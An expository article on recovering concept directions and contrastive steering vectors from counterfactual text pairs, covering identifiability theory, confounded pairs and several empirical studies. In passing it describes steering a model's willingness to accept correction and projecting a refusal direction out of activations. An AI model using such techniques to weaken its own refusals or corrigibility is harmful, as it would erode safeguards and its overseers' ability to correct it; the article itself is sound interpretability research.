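# Identifying concept directions in language models from counterfactual text pairs

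## Concept directions, steering vectors and identifiability

A concept direction is a vector in a language model's activation space, the space of internal numbers that the model computes as it processes text. An activation moves along this vector when one concept, such as the sentiment or language of the text, changes and all others stay fixed. Researchers add concept directions to a model's activations to steer its output, and they hope to learn from them how the model represents concepts. They usually estimate a direction by running pairs of texts that should differ only in the concept through the model and subtracting one text's activations from the other's.

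The subtraction always returns a vector, but that vector may not be the concept's direction. Much of the mathematics for determining when it is comes from causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning that studies how to recover the hidden variables that generated a dataset.

### Activations and the next-token formula

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds its result to a running total. The running total at one layer and one token position is an activation. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, an activation has 1,600 numbers, so one can treat it as a point in 1,600-dimensional space.

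After the final layer, the activation at the last token is all that the model uses to predict what comes next. This is the context vector, λ(x) for a text x. The model also holds a token vector γ(y), of the same length, for every token y in its vocabulary. (Machine-learning papers call the two vectors the embedding and the unembedding.) To get a probability for each possible next token, the model takes the dot product of the context vector with each token vector, exponentiates, and divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to one:

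P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)), where the sum runs over every token y′.

This is the softmax formula, in the notation of Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. The total cancels when one compares two tokens:

log [P("queen" | x) / P("king" | x)] = λ(x)·(γ("queen") − γ("king")).

So the difference between two token vectors measures how strongly the model favors one token over the other in a given context. The dot product of λ(x) with the "queen" vector minus the "king" vector is the model's log-odds for "queen" over "king".

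### Steering with pairs of texts

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built a steering vector from a single pair of texts, the words "Love" and "Hate". They padded the shorter text so that both had the same number of tokens, ran each through the model, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at one chosen layer. To apply the vector, they multiplied it by a strength and added it to the activations of a new prompt at the same layer. Adding the vector changed the model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love.

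A single pair may carry a good deal of accident. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each of their pairs consists of one multiple-choice question followed by one of two answer letters. For instance, a question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, and one letter means yes and the other no. They subtract the activations at the answer letter and take the mean:

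v = (1/n) Σ [z(question, desired answer) − z(question, opposite answer)],

where z is the activation and n the number of pairs. They then add v, times a multiplier, at every token position after the prompt. On questions like the one about slang, which test whether a model accepts correction, Llama 2 13B Chat (a Meta model) gave the accepting answer an average probability of 0.57. Adding the vector once raised that to 0.83 and subtracting it once lowered it to 0.45. Larger multipliers made the model's free-form text worse. The recipe remains in use: *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) builds its own steering vectors from the same difference of means.

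Subtracting one text's activations from the other's gives a difference vector for that pair, and averaging these vectors over many pairs gives a contrastive steering vector. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that the average should represent only the intended concept because the question is the same in both texts, so its contribution cancels. This is plausible, but checking it requires an account of how activations represent concepts.

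### The linear representation hypothesis

The simplest account is linear. Suppose that every text has a list c of concept values, one number per concept. Under the linear representation hypothesis, the activation is

z = Ac,

where A is a fixed matrix with one column for each concept. Column k is the concept direction of concept k, written aₖ. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, state the hypothesis in this form. Nobody observes A or c. A researcher has the texts and the activations.

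Under the hypothesis, if the concept values of two texts differ by a list δ, the concept shift, then their activations differ by Aδ. Two texts that differ in one concept and agree in every other make a counterfactual pair. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the term in the same sense, for lists of concept values that differ in one entry. If the texts in a pair differ only in concept k, then only the kth entry of δ is nonzero, so the difference vector is a multiple of aₖ. Everything the texts share cancels in the subtraction.

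Joshi and colleagues expect a language to involve far more concepts than an activation has dimensions. If so, nobody could solve z = Ac for c, even knowing A. Because the other concepts drop out, differences between paired texts involve only the varying concepts, those that change in at least some pairs of the dataset. There may be few enough of these for the problem to have a solution.

Other authors use the hypothesis's name for looser claims. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Several models represent the days of the week in a circle, which is evidence against the strong version. The theory that starts from the softmax formula applies only to the last layer, as Lee and colleagues point out, but Turner and colleagues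 found steering most effective in the middle layers. For now z = Ac is an assumption, and whether trained models satisfy it is an empirical question.

### A model with two concepts

A small example shows most of what can go wrong. Let activations have two coordinates, and let texts vary in two concepts, sentiment (concept 1) and language (concept 2), with concept directions

a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.5, 1).

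A text with concept values c₁ and c₂ then has the activation z = (c₁ + 0.5c₂, c₂). A text with sentiment 2 and language 1 has the activation (2.5, 1). Raising its sentiment by one unit moves the activation to (3.5, 1), which is a step along a₁. So adding a₁ changes sentiment alone.

Now try to read sentiment off the activation. The obvious move is to take the dot product with a₁, but that gives 2.5 for a text whose sentiment is 2. The extra half unit comes from language, because a₂ leans towards a₁. A correct gauge must respond to a₁ and ignore a₂, and the only vector r₁ with r₁·a₁ = 1 and r₁·a₂ = 0 is

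r₁ = (1, −0.5).

It gives 2.5 − 0.5 = 2, as it should. This is the reading direction for sentiment. Its cosine with a₁ is 1/√1.25, or about 0.89, so the two vectors are about 27 degrees apart.

Steering with the reading direction r₁ changes language as well as sentiment, even though its cosine with the concept direction a₁ is 0.89. Because r₁ equals 1.25a₁ − 0.5a₂, adding it raises sentiment by 1.25 units and shifts language by −0.5 units. In general, the concept directions are the columns of A and the reading directions are the rows of its inverse. A concept's reading direction lines up with its concept direction only if the concept direction is at right angles to all the others.

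Park and colleagues prove the corresponding facts for the softmax formula. If the token differences for a concept ("queen" minus "king", "woman" minus "man") all point the same way, that shared direction measures the concept in context vectors. Changing the concept requires a different vector, the shared direction of differences between contexts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". This second vector has a zero dot product with the measuring direction of any other concept that can vary freely, just as a₁·r₂ is zero in the example, where r₂ = (0, 1) measures language. They also warn about probes, which are linear classifiers trained to predict a concept from activations. If the French texts in the training data were mostly about men, a probe's vector could reflect that correlation.

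Steering vectors and probe vectors also transform differently when the coordinates change. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) observe in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that if an invertible matrix M changes the coordinates of every activation, a steering vector v becomes Mv, while a probe vector w becomes (M⁻¹)ᵀw. If M is the inverse of A in the example, both a₁ and r₁ become (1, 0), so the 27-degree gap between them depends on the coordinates as well as the concepts. Converting a reading direction into a concept direction therefore requires a further choice of how to measure angles.

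Researchers often overlook this in practice. Yao and colleagues discuss work by Arditi and colleagues on refusal, the habit of declining harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues added one difference-of-means vector to activations and separately projected its direction out of them. Projecting a direction out means measuring how much of the vector an activation contains and subtracting that amount, so the same vector is used for both reading and steering. In the two-concept model, projecting out a₁ changes (c₁ + 0.5c₂, c₂) to (0, c₂). Although the first coordinate is now zero, the sentiment value is −0.5c₂, so sentiment has not been removed and now depends on language.

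### What identifiability means

The discussion so far assumed that A is known. A researcher who has only data must ask whether A is identifiable. A quantity is identifiable from a given kind of data if the data determine it up to a stated ambiguity. Some ambiguity nearly always remains, and the usefulness of an identifiability result depends on what that ambiguity is.

| What the data leave open | What one recovers in the two-concept model | One vector per concept? |
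|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | a₁ and a₂, each times an unknown nonzero number | Yes |
| Reordering and rescaling | The same two vectors, without knowing which is which | Yes, once someone has named them |
| Any invertible linear map | Some pair of vectors that spans the plane | No |

Unknown scale does little harm, since anyone who steers has to choose a multiplier anyway, and a wrong sign shows up on the first attempt. If the order of the vectors is unknown, matching them to concepts takes a little more work. Joshi and colleagues suggest adding each vector in turn, generating text, and checking which concept changed.

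By contrast, when the data determine A only up to an invertible linear map, each recovered vector may change every varying concept at once, as Joshi and colleagues show. For example, we can replace a₁ and a₂ with their sum and difference, (1.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), and the concept values with (c₁ + c₂)/2 and (c₁ − c₂)/2. The text at (2.5, 1) then has the values 1.5 and 0.5, and 1.5 × (1.5, 1) + 0.5 × (0.5, −1) is again (2.5, 1). The new description also reproduces every other activation, so the activations alone give no reason to prefer the original. Yet adding (1.5, 1) raises sentiment and language together. Separating the concepts requires the costly labelled data that one hoped to avoid, namely further pairs for each concept in which only that one, known concept changes.

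Collecting more unlabelled text does not remove the problem. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) gives the classical example. If hidden factors follow a standard normal distribution and combine linearly, one can rotate the factors, rotate the mixing matrix to compensate, and get exactly the same distribution of data. This ambiguity does not arise when the factors are independent and non-normal, as long as the mixing is linear. If the mixing may be an arbitrary nonlinear function, recovery from unlabelled data is impossible without additional structure, a result that *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) credits to Hyvärinen and Pajunen in 1999 and Locatello and colleagues in 2019. Moran and Aragam name two solutions: restricting the model or gathering richer data. Pairs are one kind of richer data. In 2020 Locatello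 and colleagues studied paired observations in which some unknown subset of the hidden variables changes and the rest stay the same. The two-concept model shows why such pairs help. When only sentiment rises by one unit, the activation moves by (1, 0). This is a change in one value under the original description, but a change of half a unit in both values under the sum-and-difference description. Knowing that only one concept changed, even without knowing which, is therefore enough to rule out the second description.

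### Identification and estimation

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. This is easily confused with having enough data, which is a matter of estimation. An estimate is good if the sample is large enough to bring it close to whatever unlimited data would give. Panickssery and colleagues' statement that hundreds of diverse pairs reduce the noise in a steering vector is about estimation.

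Suppose that in the two-concept model every pair raises sentiment by one unit and, because of some habit of the writer, also raises language by 0.4. Each difference vector is then a₁ + 0.4a₂ = (1.2, 0.4), plus noise. The average over ten pairs will be near (1.2, 0.4), and the average over a million will be almost exactly that, so adding pairs will never make it approach a multiple of (1, 0). Language is a nuisance concept here, meaning one that varies within the pairs although nobody intended it to. No test on these pairs could detect this, because sentiment and language change together in all of them. A bigger model would not help either. Joshi and colleagues note in *Position* that identifiability guarantees hold regardless of model size, data scale or compute, and the same is true of failures of identifiability. Pairs in which sentiment changes and language doesn't would help.

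## What makes two texts a counterfactual pair

In the two-concept model, every text has a list of concept values, so we can recognize a counterfactual pair by checking that exactly one value differs. Real texts have no such list, so someone has to decide what counts as a concept and what must stay the same when one concept changes.

### Setting one concept and holding the others

Park and colleagues define a concept as any factor that one can change in isolation. Formally, it is a hidden variable W that is influenced by the context and in turn influences the next word. They restrict W to two values, 0 and 1, and write an arrow between them, as in male⇒female, to show which direction of change is positive. Each concept has pairs of words, Y(0) and Y(1), that differ only in W, such as "king" and "queen". They also assume that the word determines W (the output "king" always means male), so they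 can specify a concept by its word pairs.

A pair can isolate a change in one concept only if the other concepts can keep their values. Park and colleagues call two concepts W and Z causally separable if every combination of their values has a well-defined output Y(w, z). Male⇒female and English⇒French are causally separable, since all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a text cannot switch to both French and Russian at once.

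An English sentence translated into French no longer has a value for the concept English⇒Russian, so the two texts in a counterfactual pair cannot agree on every concept other than the target. We can only require them to agree on every concept that is causally separable from the target.

For whole contexts, the requirement concerns the model's own predictions. Contexts x₀ and x₁ are a pair for W if x₁ makes W = 1 more probable and if, for every causally separable concept Z,

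P(Z | W, x₁) = P(Z | W, x₀).

"She is the monarch of England" makes a female next word more likely than "He is the monarch of England" does. For the two sentences to be a counterfactual pair, French words must also be exactly as likely among female next words after either sentence. A person cannot check this by reading the sentences. If a model associates "she" with one particular queen, and so with one century, the sentences may not meet the condition even though they differ by a single word. Park and colleagues say that prompts which meet it are difficult to find, so they use word pairs instead and convert the resulting vectors into steering vectors with a change of geometry called the causal inner product.

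### The 27 sets of word pairs

Park and colleagues collected 27 sets of word pairs, one set for each concept, for their experiments on Llama 2 7B. The sets contain between 4 and 63 pairs each, for a total of 641 pairs.

| Kind of change | Sets | Examples | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb endings | 6 | accept → accepts, adding → added | 200 |
| Words built from other words | 6 | accept → acceptable, able → unable | 62 |
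| Other grammar and spelling | 5 | album → albums, always → Always | 129 |
| Meaning and usage | 6 | actor → actress, Austria → Vienna, ant → black | 112 |
| Language | 4 | April → avril, ami → Freund | 138 |

According to the appendix, 18 of the sets (22 in the main text) come from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, a collection for testing word analogies. ChatGPT-4 generated eight more sets, and the country capitals come from a separate file.

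Both words of a pair must be single tokens, since only tokens have token vectors. The model splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so any pair with "princess" must be excluded. There is no such remedy when a single-token word is also a piece of other words. The model uses the tokens for the French words "bas" and "est" in "basalt" and "estuary" too, so the same vectors must represent both uses. Park and colleagues report that this adds a lot of noise.

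Some of the sets fit the definition much better than others. "Album" and "albums" differ in little besides number, but an ant and the color black differ in far more than one factor. The English⇒French example, "April" and "avril", changes capitalization as well as language, and capitalization is itself one of the 27 concepts. Every French⇒German noun pair has the same defect, because German capitalizes all its nouns. Park and colleagues found that their capitalization direction overlaps with those of the language pairs other than French⇒Spanish, and they suggest differing capitalization rules as a reason.

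They tested each set by asking whether its difference vectors line up with a common direction better than those of random word pairs do. They single out only thing⇒part, with pairs like "bus" and "seats", as failing. The thing⇒color set, which includes the ant example, passed. Passing is weak evidence that a set isolates one concept, because pairs that all share the same unintended change will also line up.

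A single pair may also fit several concepts, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out. "King" and "queen" differ in sex, but they are also different chess pieces. Adding "actor" and "actress" rules out the chess reading, so varied pairs help narrow down the concept as well as reduce noise.

### The same scene before and after a change

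In causal representation learning, the two halves of a pair are assumed to share some of the hidden factors that generated them. Most of this work concerns images. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello et al., 2020) assumes that the value of each hidden factor, such as an object's shape, color or position, is drawn independently of the others, and that an unknown function turns these values into an image. To produce the second image, some factors keep their values, the rest get new ones, and the same function is applied again.

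The proof needs some regularity in these changes. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), which presents the same model, assumes that the number of changed factors is constant across pairs and gives a separate strategy for when it varies. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) explains that the pairs determine the factors under such conditions. One can then learn a map from images to coordinates in which each factor has its own coordinate.

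*Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2022) allows the factors to have any continuous distribution. What one can recover from the pairs then depends on how the changes overlap. If every change affects either factors 1 and 2 or factors 3 and 4, one can recover the two blocks but cannot separate the factors within each block. If some changes affect factors 1 and 2 while others affect factors 2 and 3, one can recover factor 2 up to order and scale, because it is the only factor common to both.

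Factors that cause one another make the problem harder. Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, prove that pairs from before and after random, unknown interventions determine the variables and the causal structure that links them. According to *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023), this requires perfect interventions on every variable, meaning interventions that cut a variable off from its usual causes.

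The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal knowledge: which things occur together, what happens when someone intervenes, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) places before-and-after pairs on the third level and notes that they carry much more information than the distribution of outcomes after an intervention.

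All these theorems require so much because they start from raw observations such as pixels. Turning a red ball blue changes one group of pixels if the ball is on the left and another if it is on the right, so subtracting two images gives no fixed "color direction". One has to learn to invert the unknown function first. If a trained model's activations satisfy z = Ac, that step is unnecessary, and a single clean pair gives the concept direction up to scale, whatever the starting text. The other concepts may have any distribution, and they need no pairs of their own unless one also wants a reading direction. The remaining difficulties are justifying the assumption that activations are linear in the concepts and producing clean pairs.

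### What the same model would have written

Researchers can't rerun the process that produced a human-written text with one concept changed, but they can come closer with text from a language model. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) do this in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* by separating the model's computation from the randomness of sampling.

Their method uses a standard fact about softmax. One can sample a token by adding an independent random number to every token's score and picking the token with the largest total. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided, each token is picked with exactly its softmax probability. Once the random numbers are known, the text is fully determined, so one can change the model, keep the same random numbers and generate again.

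Suppose the scores of "he" and "she" are 2.0 and 1.0, and the noise is 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 2.3 and 1.9, so the model writes "he". An intervention moves both scores to 1.5. With the same noise, the totals are 1.8 and 2.4, so the model would have written "she". Had the noise been 1.4 and 0.2, it would have written "he" both times. The counterfactual is therefore specific to one sentence, and sampling from the changed model with new noise would not reveal it.

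For a sentence that already exists, the noise is unknown, but the chosen token at each position must have had the largest total. Ravfogel and colleagues draw that largest total from its known distribution, draw the other totals on the condition that they fall below it, and subtract the scores from the totals to get the noise. They then run the changed model with this noise, drawing more if the new text is longer than the original.

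They applied this to GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B under several interventions meant to be precise. For each intervention, they took 500 continuations of openings from random Wikipedia sentences, which should have been unrelated to it. The most precise intervention was MEMIT, a method that edits a single fact in a model's weights. Editing the model to place the Louvre in Rome, or koalas in New Zealand, still changed the unrelated sentences by 10 to 15 percent, measured by edit distance. This figure overstates the edit's direct effect, because one changed word alters the context for every word after it.

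Ravfogel and colleagues also looked at 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, only 54.6 percent of the counterfactuals placed it in Rome, and the rest still placed it in Paris. Other details changed too. A sentence in which Bernard le Gendre founded the museum in 1308 became one in which Pope Hadrian founded it in 1108. This may be a side effect of the edit or, as they acknowledge, an association the model already had between Rome and popes.

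The method has two limits as a source of pairs for concept directions. First, the counterfactual depends on an assumption about how sampling works. A different sampling procedure can assign the same probabilities to tokens as the assumed one, before and after the intervention, and still produce different counterfactuals. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that if sampling adds independent, identically distributed noise to the scores and picks the largest result, the noise must be Gumbel, but they defend that assumption about sampling by precedent and convenience. Second, and more important here, the intervention that separates the two texts need not change only one concept. To get pairs that differ only in gender, one would already need an intervention that changes only gender, which is what the pairs were meant to help find.

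### How researchers make pairs

In practice most pairs come from editing or writing text. Consider a restaurant review: "The soup was delicious and the waiter smiled at us."

The simplest edit is to replace one word, here "delicious" with "disgusting". The smiling waiter is still in the review, so the new version is mixed rather than negative. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the general difficulty with a news article about Donald Trump. If his name were deleted, a classifier could probably still identify him as the subject, because the concept is spread over the whole text. Substitution can therefore leave part of the concept unchanged. It can also change properties unrelated to the concept, since the new word may be rarer than the old one or split into more tokens.

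Slot templates, such as "The [dish] was [adjective]", keep the sentence structure fixed and let a researcher produce every combination of dish and sentiment. The words in the slots still bring their own associations, and a direction from one template may not apply to other text. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) found a similar problem in 46 vision models. Changing 2 to 3 always had a detectable common direction within one type of image, such as handwritten digits or pictures of fingers, but a direction from one type carried over to another in only 47 percent of the tests.

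A human editor can rewrite the review so that it reads as negative throughout but is otherwise the same. The editor judges what counts as the same, so the editor's habits can introduce other differences. If editors make complaints longer than compliments, for example, length becomes a nuisance concept in every pair.

A language model can do the rewriting at scale, which Feder and colleagues considered out of reach for most purposes in 2021. Current models write such versions fluently, but the versions still need to be checked. A model that associates popes with Rome may change the museum's founder along with its location, and the result will still read well.

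Panickssery and colleagues use matched answers, which require no rewriting because only the answer letter differs. Unless the desired answer is A as often as it is B, the average will include the contrast between the two letters. The answers also differ in anything that correlates with the concept. If consenting to a change always means answering yes, the pairs cannot separate consent from a general tendency to agree. Separating them requires questions in which consenting means answering no.

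Finally, one can pair existing items. Sonthalia and colleagues matched each image of a 2 with an image of a 3 to minimize the total distance between the model's representations of the paired images. This assumes that images with nearby representations match in stroke width, style and everything else except the number, but whether they do is part of what one would like to find out.

### Concepts that cannot change alone

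A text and its translation can be a counterfactual pair even though every word changes, because the definition counts the concepts that differ, not the words. "King" and "roi", for example, can agree in every concept but language. But a language also imposes properties that a translator can't change, so a pair can differ in more than language. One of Park and colleagues' German⇒Spanish pairs is "Arbeit" and "trabajo", which both mean work, but the German noun is feminine and the Spanish one is masculine.

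*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses word translations as counterfactual pairs, calling them a practical proxy for ideal interventions. It examines all 28 pairings of eight languages in three models. Most language contrasts were nearly independent, and the remaining overlap followed linguistic similarity. The paper argues that results this consistent across contrasts and models are unlikely to come from quirks of vocabulary alone. But every contrast relied on word translations, so a defect common to all of them would appear just as consistently.

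Other concepts have no obvious second value. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether a text is about an animal. One could replace "dog" with "chair" or "justice", but either replacement would also change other things about the text. The paper extends the theory to represent such concepts.

The hardest case is a concept that causes others. Feder and colleagues observe that Trump's presence in the article affects the adjectives, the other politicians the writer mentions and probably much else. Someone who replaces him with another politician must decide whether to keep the adjectives or change them to those the writer would have chosen for the new subject. The first kind of pair changes one entry in the list of concept values, while the second changes several because it includes the effects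 of the replacement, as the interventions of Brehmer and colleagues do. This choice doesn't arise in the model of Locatello and colleagues, because its factors are independent.

The two kinds of pair give different vectors. Let a₁ be the concept direction for the politician and a₂ the one for harsh adjectives, and suppose that changing the politician makes the adjectives 0.4 units harsher. The first pair gives a₁ and the second gives a₁ + 0.4a₂. The writer whose language drifted along with the sentiment produced the same kind of sum, but here the drift is a real consequence of changing the politician, so the pair contains no mistake. Since a concept direction is defined with all other concepts fixed, the direction for the politician is a₁. Estimating it requires articles that describe the new politician in adjectives meant for the old one, and few people would write such articles.

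Feder and colleagues respond by asking the researcher to draw a causal graph and name the concepts to hold fixed, called control concepts. They then train a copy of the language model to forget the target concept while retaining the control concepts, which avoids having to write the difficult text. The choice of controls still depends on the researcher's view of what generates a text, so two researchers with different graphs can disagree about whether the same two articles are a counterfactual pair.

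## When averaging pair differences recovers a concept's direction

A contrastive steering vector averages over many pairs, so it could recover the concept's direction even if hardly any of them is a perfect counterfactual pair. Accidental changes cancel in the average if they go one way in some pairs and the opposite way in others, but not if they go the same way in most pairs. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a few lines of algebra show exactly what remains.

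### What the average contains

Take n pairs, and write δᵢₖ for the change in concept k between the two texts of pair i. Since z = Ac, the difference vector of pair i is the sum of all the concept directions, each multiplied by its change:

dᵢ = δᵢ₁a₁ + δᵢ₂a₂ + δᵢ₃a₃ + …

Averaging the difference vectors averages each of these coefficients separately. Let δ̄ₖ be the mean change in concept k over all the pairs, and let t be the target concept. Then the contrastive steering vector is

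v = δ̄ₜaₜ + Σ δ̄ₖaₖ, where the sum runs over the nuisance concepts k.

The first term is the target's direction times its mean shift, which is the part the researcher wants. The second is the sum of every nuisance concept's direction times its own mean shift. So v is a nonzero multiple of aₜ if the target's mean shift is nonzero and every nuisance concept's mean shift is zero. These conditions are also necessary if no varying concept's direction is a linear combination of the others. Otherwise, the nuisance terms might happen to cancel one another, but researchers can't rely on that.

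The condition applies to the average over pairs, so individual pairs may violate it badly. In the two-concept model, suppose that half the pairs raise sentiment and language by one unit each, while the other half raise sentiment by one and lower language by one. None of these is a counterfactual pair, because each changes language as well as sentiment. Their difference vectors are (1.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), and the average is (1, 0), which is exactly the direction of sentiment. The changes in language cancel, but a much smaller change that occurred in every pair would remain in the average and pull it away from that direction.

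The average also doesn't depend on how a given set of texts is paired, because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means. A researcher can therefore collect positive and negative reviews separately and subtract one group's mean activation from the other's. The formula still holds, with δ̄ₖ now the difference between the two groups' average values of concept k. Pairing does give a reason to expect the nuisance shifts to be zero, because someone wrote the second text in each pair to match the first.

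Here are three cases in the two-concept model, with a sentiment shift of one unit in each:

| Data | Mean shift in language | Average difference | Cosine with a₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pairs | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Pairs in which language always rises by one unit | 1 | (1.5, 1) | 0.83 |
| Unpaired groups whose average language differs by 0.6 | 0.6 | (1.3, 0.6) | 0.91 |

Adding the third vector changes language by 0.6 units for every unit of sentiment, despite its cosine of 0.91. A different multiplier won't help, since it scales both changes by the same factor.

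### Bias and sampling error

Collecting more pairs reduces sampling error but not bias. Suppose each pair is equally likely to raise or lower language by one unit. The expected shift is zero, but the mean shift in a sample of n pairs typically differs from zero by about 1/√n. The error is about 0.2a₂ with 25 pairs and 0.02a₂ with 2,500, so the average approaches (1, 0). If language instead rises in 80 percent of the pairs and falls in the other 20 percent, the expected shift is 0.6 and the average approaches (1.3, 0.6).

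One check is to split the pairs in half, compute a vector from each half and see whether the two agree. Close agreement means sampling error is small, but it gives no information about bias, because both halves have the same bias.

Pairing also reduces sampling error, especially when there are many concepts. Suppose 100 nuisance concepts have perpendicular directions of length one, and each varies from text to text with a standard deviation of one. If a researcher draws 64 texts independently for each group, each nuisance concept contributes an error of about √(2/64), or 0.18. The combined error vector has a length of about 1.8, so if the target concept's contribution has length one, the error is nearly twice as long. Pairs that hold all 100 concepts fixed don't have this error. When unpaired texts give a poor vector, the cause may therefore be a systematic difference between the groups or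 too few texts.

### An argument that the average must be right

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, argue that averaging over diverse pairs recovers the right vector. Their example is inference-time intervention, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make models answer more truthfully. The method runs true and false answers to the same questions through a model and selects the attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) whose activations best distinguish the two kinds of answer. During generation, it adds a scaled version of the mean difference in activations between true and false answers to the output of those heads.

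Rajendran and colleagues define a simple concept as a vector a, and its value for a text with activation z as the dot product a·z. Activations for true answers then lie close to the plane where a·z = b_T, and those for false answers lie close to a parallel plane where a·z = b_F. Every difference vector goes from the false plane to the true one, so its component along a is about the same in every pair, while its component within the plane depends on the question. If the questions are diverse enough, the components within the plane should average out, leaving a vector parallel to a.

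But this a is a reading direction, whereas clean pairs give the concept direction.

The two-concept model makes the gap visible. The reading direction for sentiment is r₁ = (1, −0.5), and every clean pair has the difference vector a₁ = (1, 0). Split a₁ into a part along r₁ and a part at right angles to it:

(1, 0) = (0.8, −0.4) + (0.2, 0.4).

The second part is the same in every clean pair, so averaging more pairs does not remove it, even though according to the argument it should average out because it lies within the plane. The average is a₁, which is not parallel to r₁.

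The argument assumes, as an appendix to the paper states, that the texts of a pair agree on every other relevant concept orthogonal to truthfulness. In the two-concept model, this assumption doesn't cover language, whose reading direction (0, 1) is not orthogonal to r₁. It instead covers the blend 0.5c₁ + 1.25c₂, whose reading direction is orthogonal to r₁. To keep this blend fixed while raising sentiment by one unit, a writer would have to lower language by 0.4. Only pairs that make this trade on average give a vector parallel to r₁, and nobody who wanted clean pairs would choose them.

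The conclusion follows if the target's concept direction is at right angles to all the others, because its reading direction and concept direction then line up. This is a substantive extra assumption, and whether it holds depends on how one measures angles. The paper's identifiability theorem can't justify it, because the theorem determines a only up to an invertible linear map, which need not preserve right angles.

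The argument also requires the unwanted components to average to zero, which diverse pairs don't guarantee. Rajendran and colleagues expect these components to be uncorrelated from one pair to the next, but uncorrelated components can still have a nonzero mean, which remains in the average. If true answers tend to be more cautious than false ones, asking about more subjects won't remove caution from the vector.

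Despite both objections, if every pair raises the target concept's value by the same amount, adding the average difference also raises it by that amount, however the nuisance concepts change. In the two-concept model, r₁·(1.5, 1) is 1, the same as for clean pairs, so adding the confounded vector changes sentiment by the intended amount, but it also changes language by an equal amount. Rajendran and colleagues describe this part of their paper as heuristic and make no formal claim for it.

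### Confounds in real models

How much this matters in practice depends on how large the nuisance shifts are in the data people use. Three papers from 2026 are relevant, each involving a different kind of confound.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest design, which deliberately introduces a confound. The researchers took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark whose concepts include references to islands and words related to fishing. They sorted the instructions into five topic groups according to the model's activations, then built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90 percent of its examples from a single group. From each dataset they computed a steering vector, the mean activation for the target concept minus the average of all the concepts' means.

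A language model scored the steered text from 0 to 2, based on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluently it read. The vector scored 0.565 with the natural mix and 0.306 with the skewed mix, a drop of 46 percent. The skewed vector's cosine with the topic direction was 0.849, so about 72 percent of its squared length lay along that direction. When Xenos and colleagues subtracted the component along the known topic direction, the score rose to 0.583, slightly above the score for the natural mix. The drop therefore came from the topic and not from another defect in the skewed data. However, a skew of 90 percent is extreme, so the experiment shows how much a severe confound can lower the score but doesn't measure how severe confounds usually are.

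The confound in that experiment was frequent, but Yuan and Vlachos (2026) study a complete one in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*. They asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model, whether a statement follows from a premise or contradicts it. For example, "Alice is married to Bob" implies "Bob is married to Alice" and contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". The model nearly always answered "entailment", and it recognized none of the 4,957 contradictions in one test.

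To repair this, they subtracted the mean activation over failures from the mean over successes at layer 13 of 16. According to the appendix, each group consisted of 100 contradictions. The model had answered the first group correctly after seeing worked examples, and it had failed on the second. A passage in the main text describes the groups differently, but only the appendix's version is consistent with a vector that pushes the model toward "contradiction". Every success ended in the word "contradiction" and every failure in the word "entailment". The difference between the means therefore mixes correct reasoning with the choice of answer word, in unknown proportions.

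Adding the vector only on contradiction problems raised accuracy on them to 100 percent. Adding it on 500 problems where "entailment" was the right answer lowered accuracy from 99.6 percent to 40.4 percent, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" 298 times. A vector that improved reasoning should not have changed these correct answers. Replacing the difference of means with the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, still lowered accuracy to 44.2 percent, so a different estimator did not remove the confound.

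Varying when the vector is added supports the same conclusion. The model writes out its reasoning before it gives its answer. Adding the vector only while the model wrote the answer word reproduced the full repair, but adding it only during the reasoning repaired nothing, so the vector seems to act almost entirely on the choice of word.

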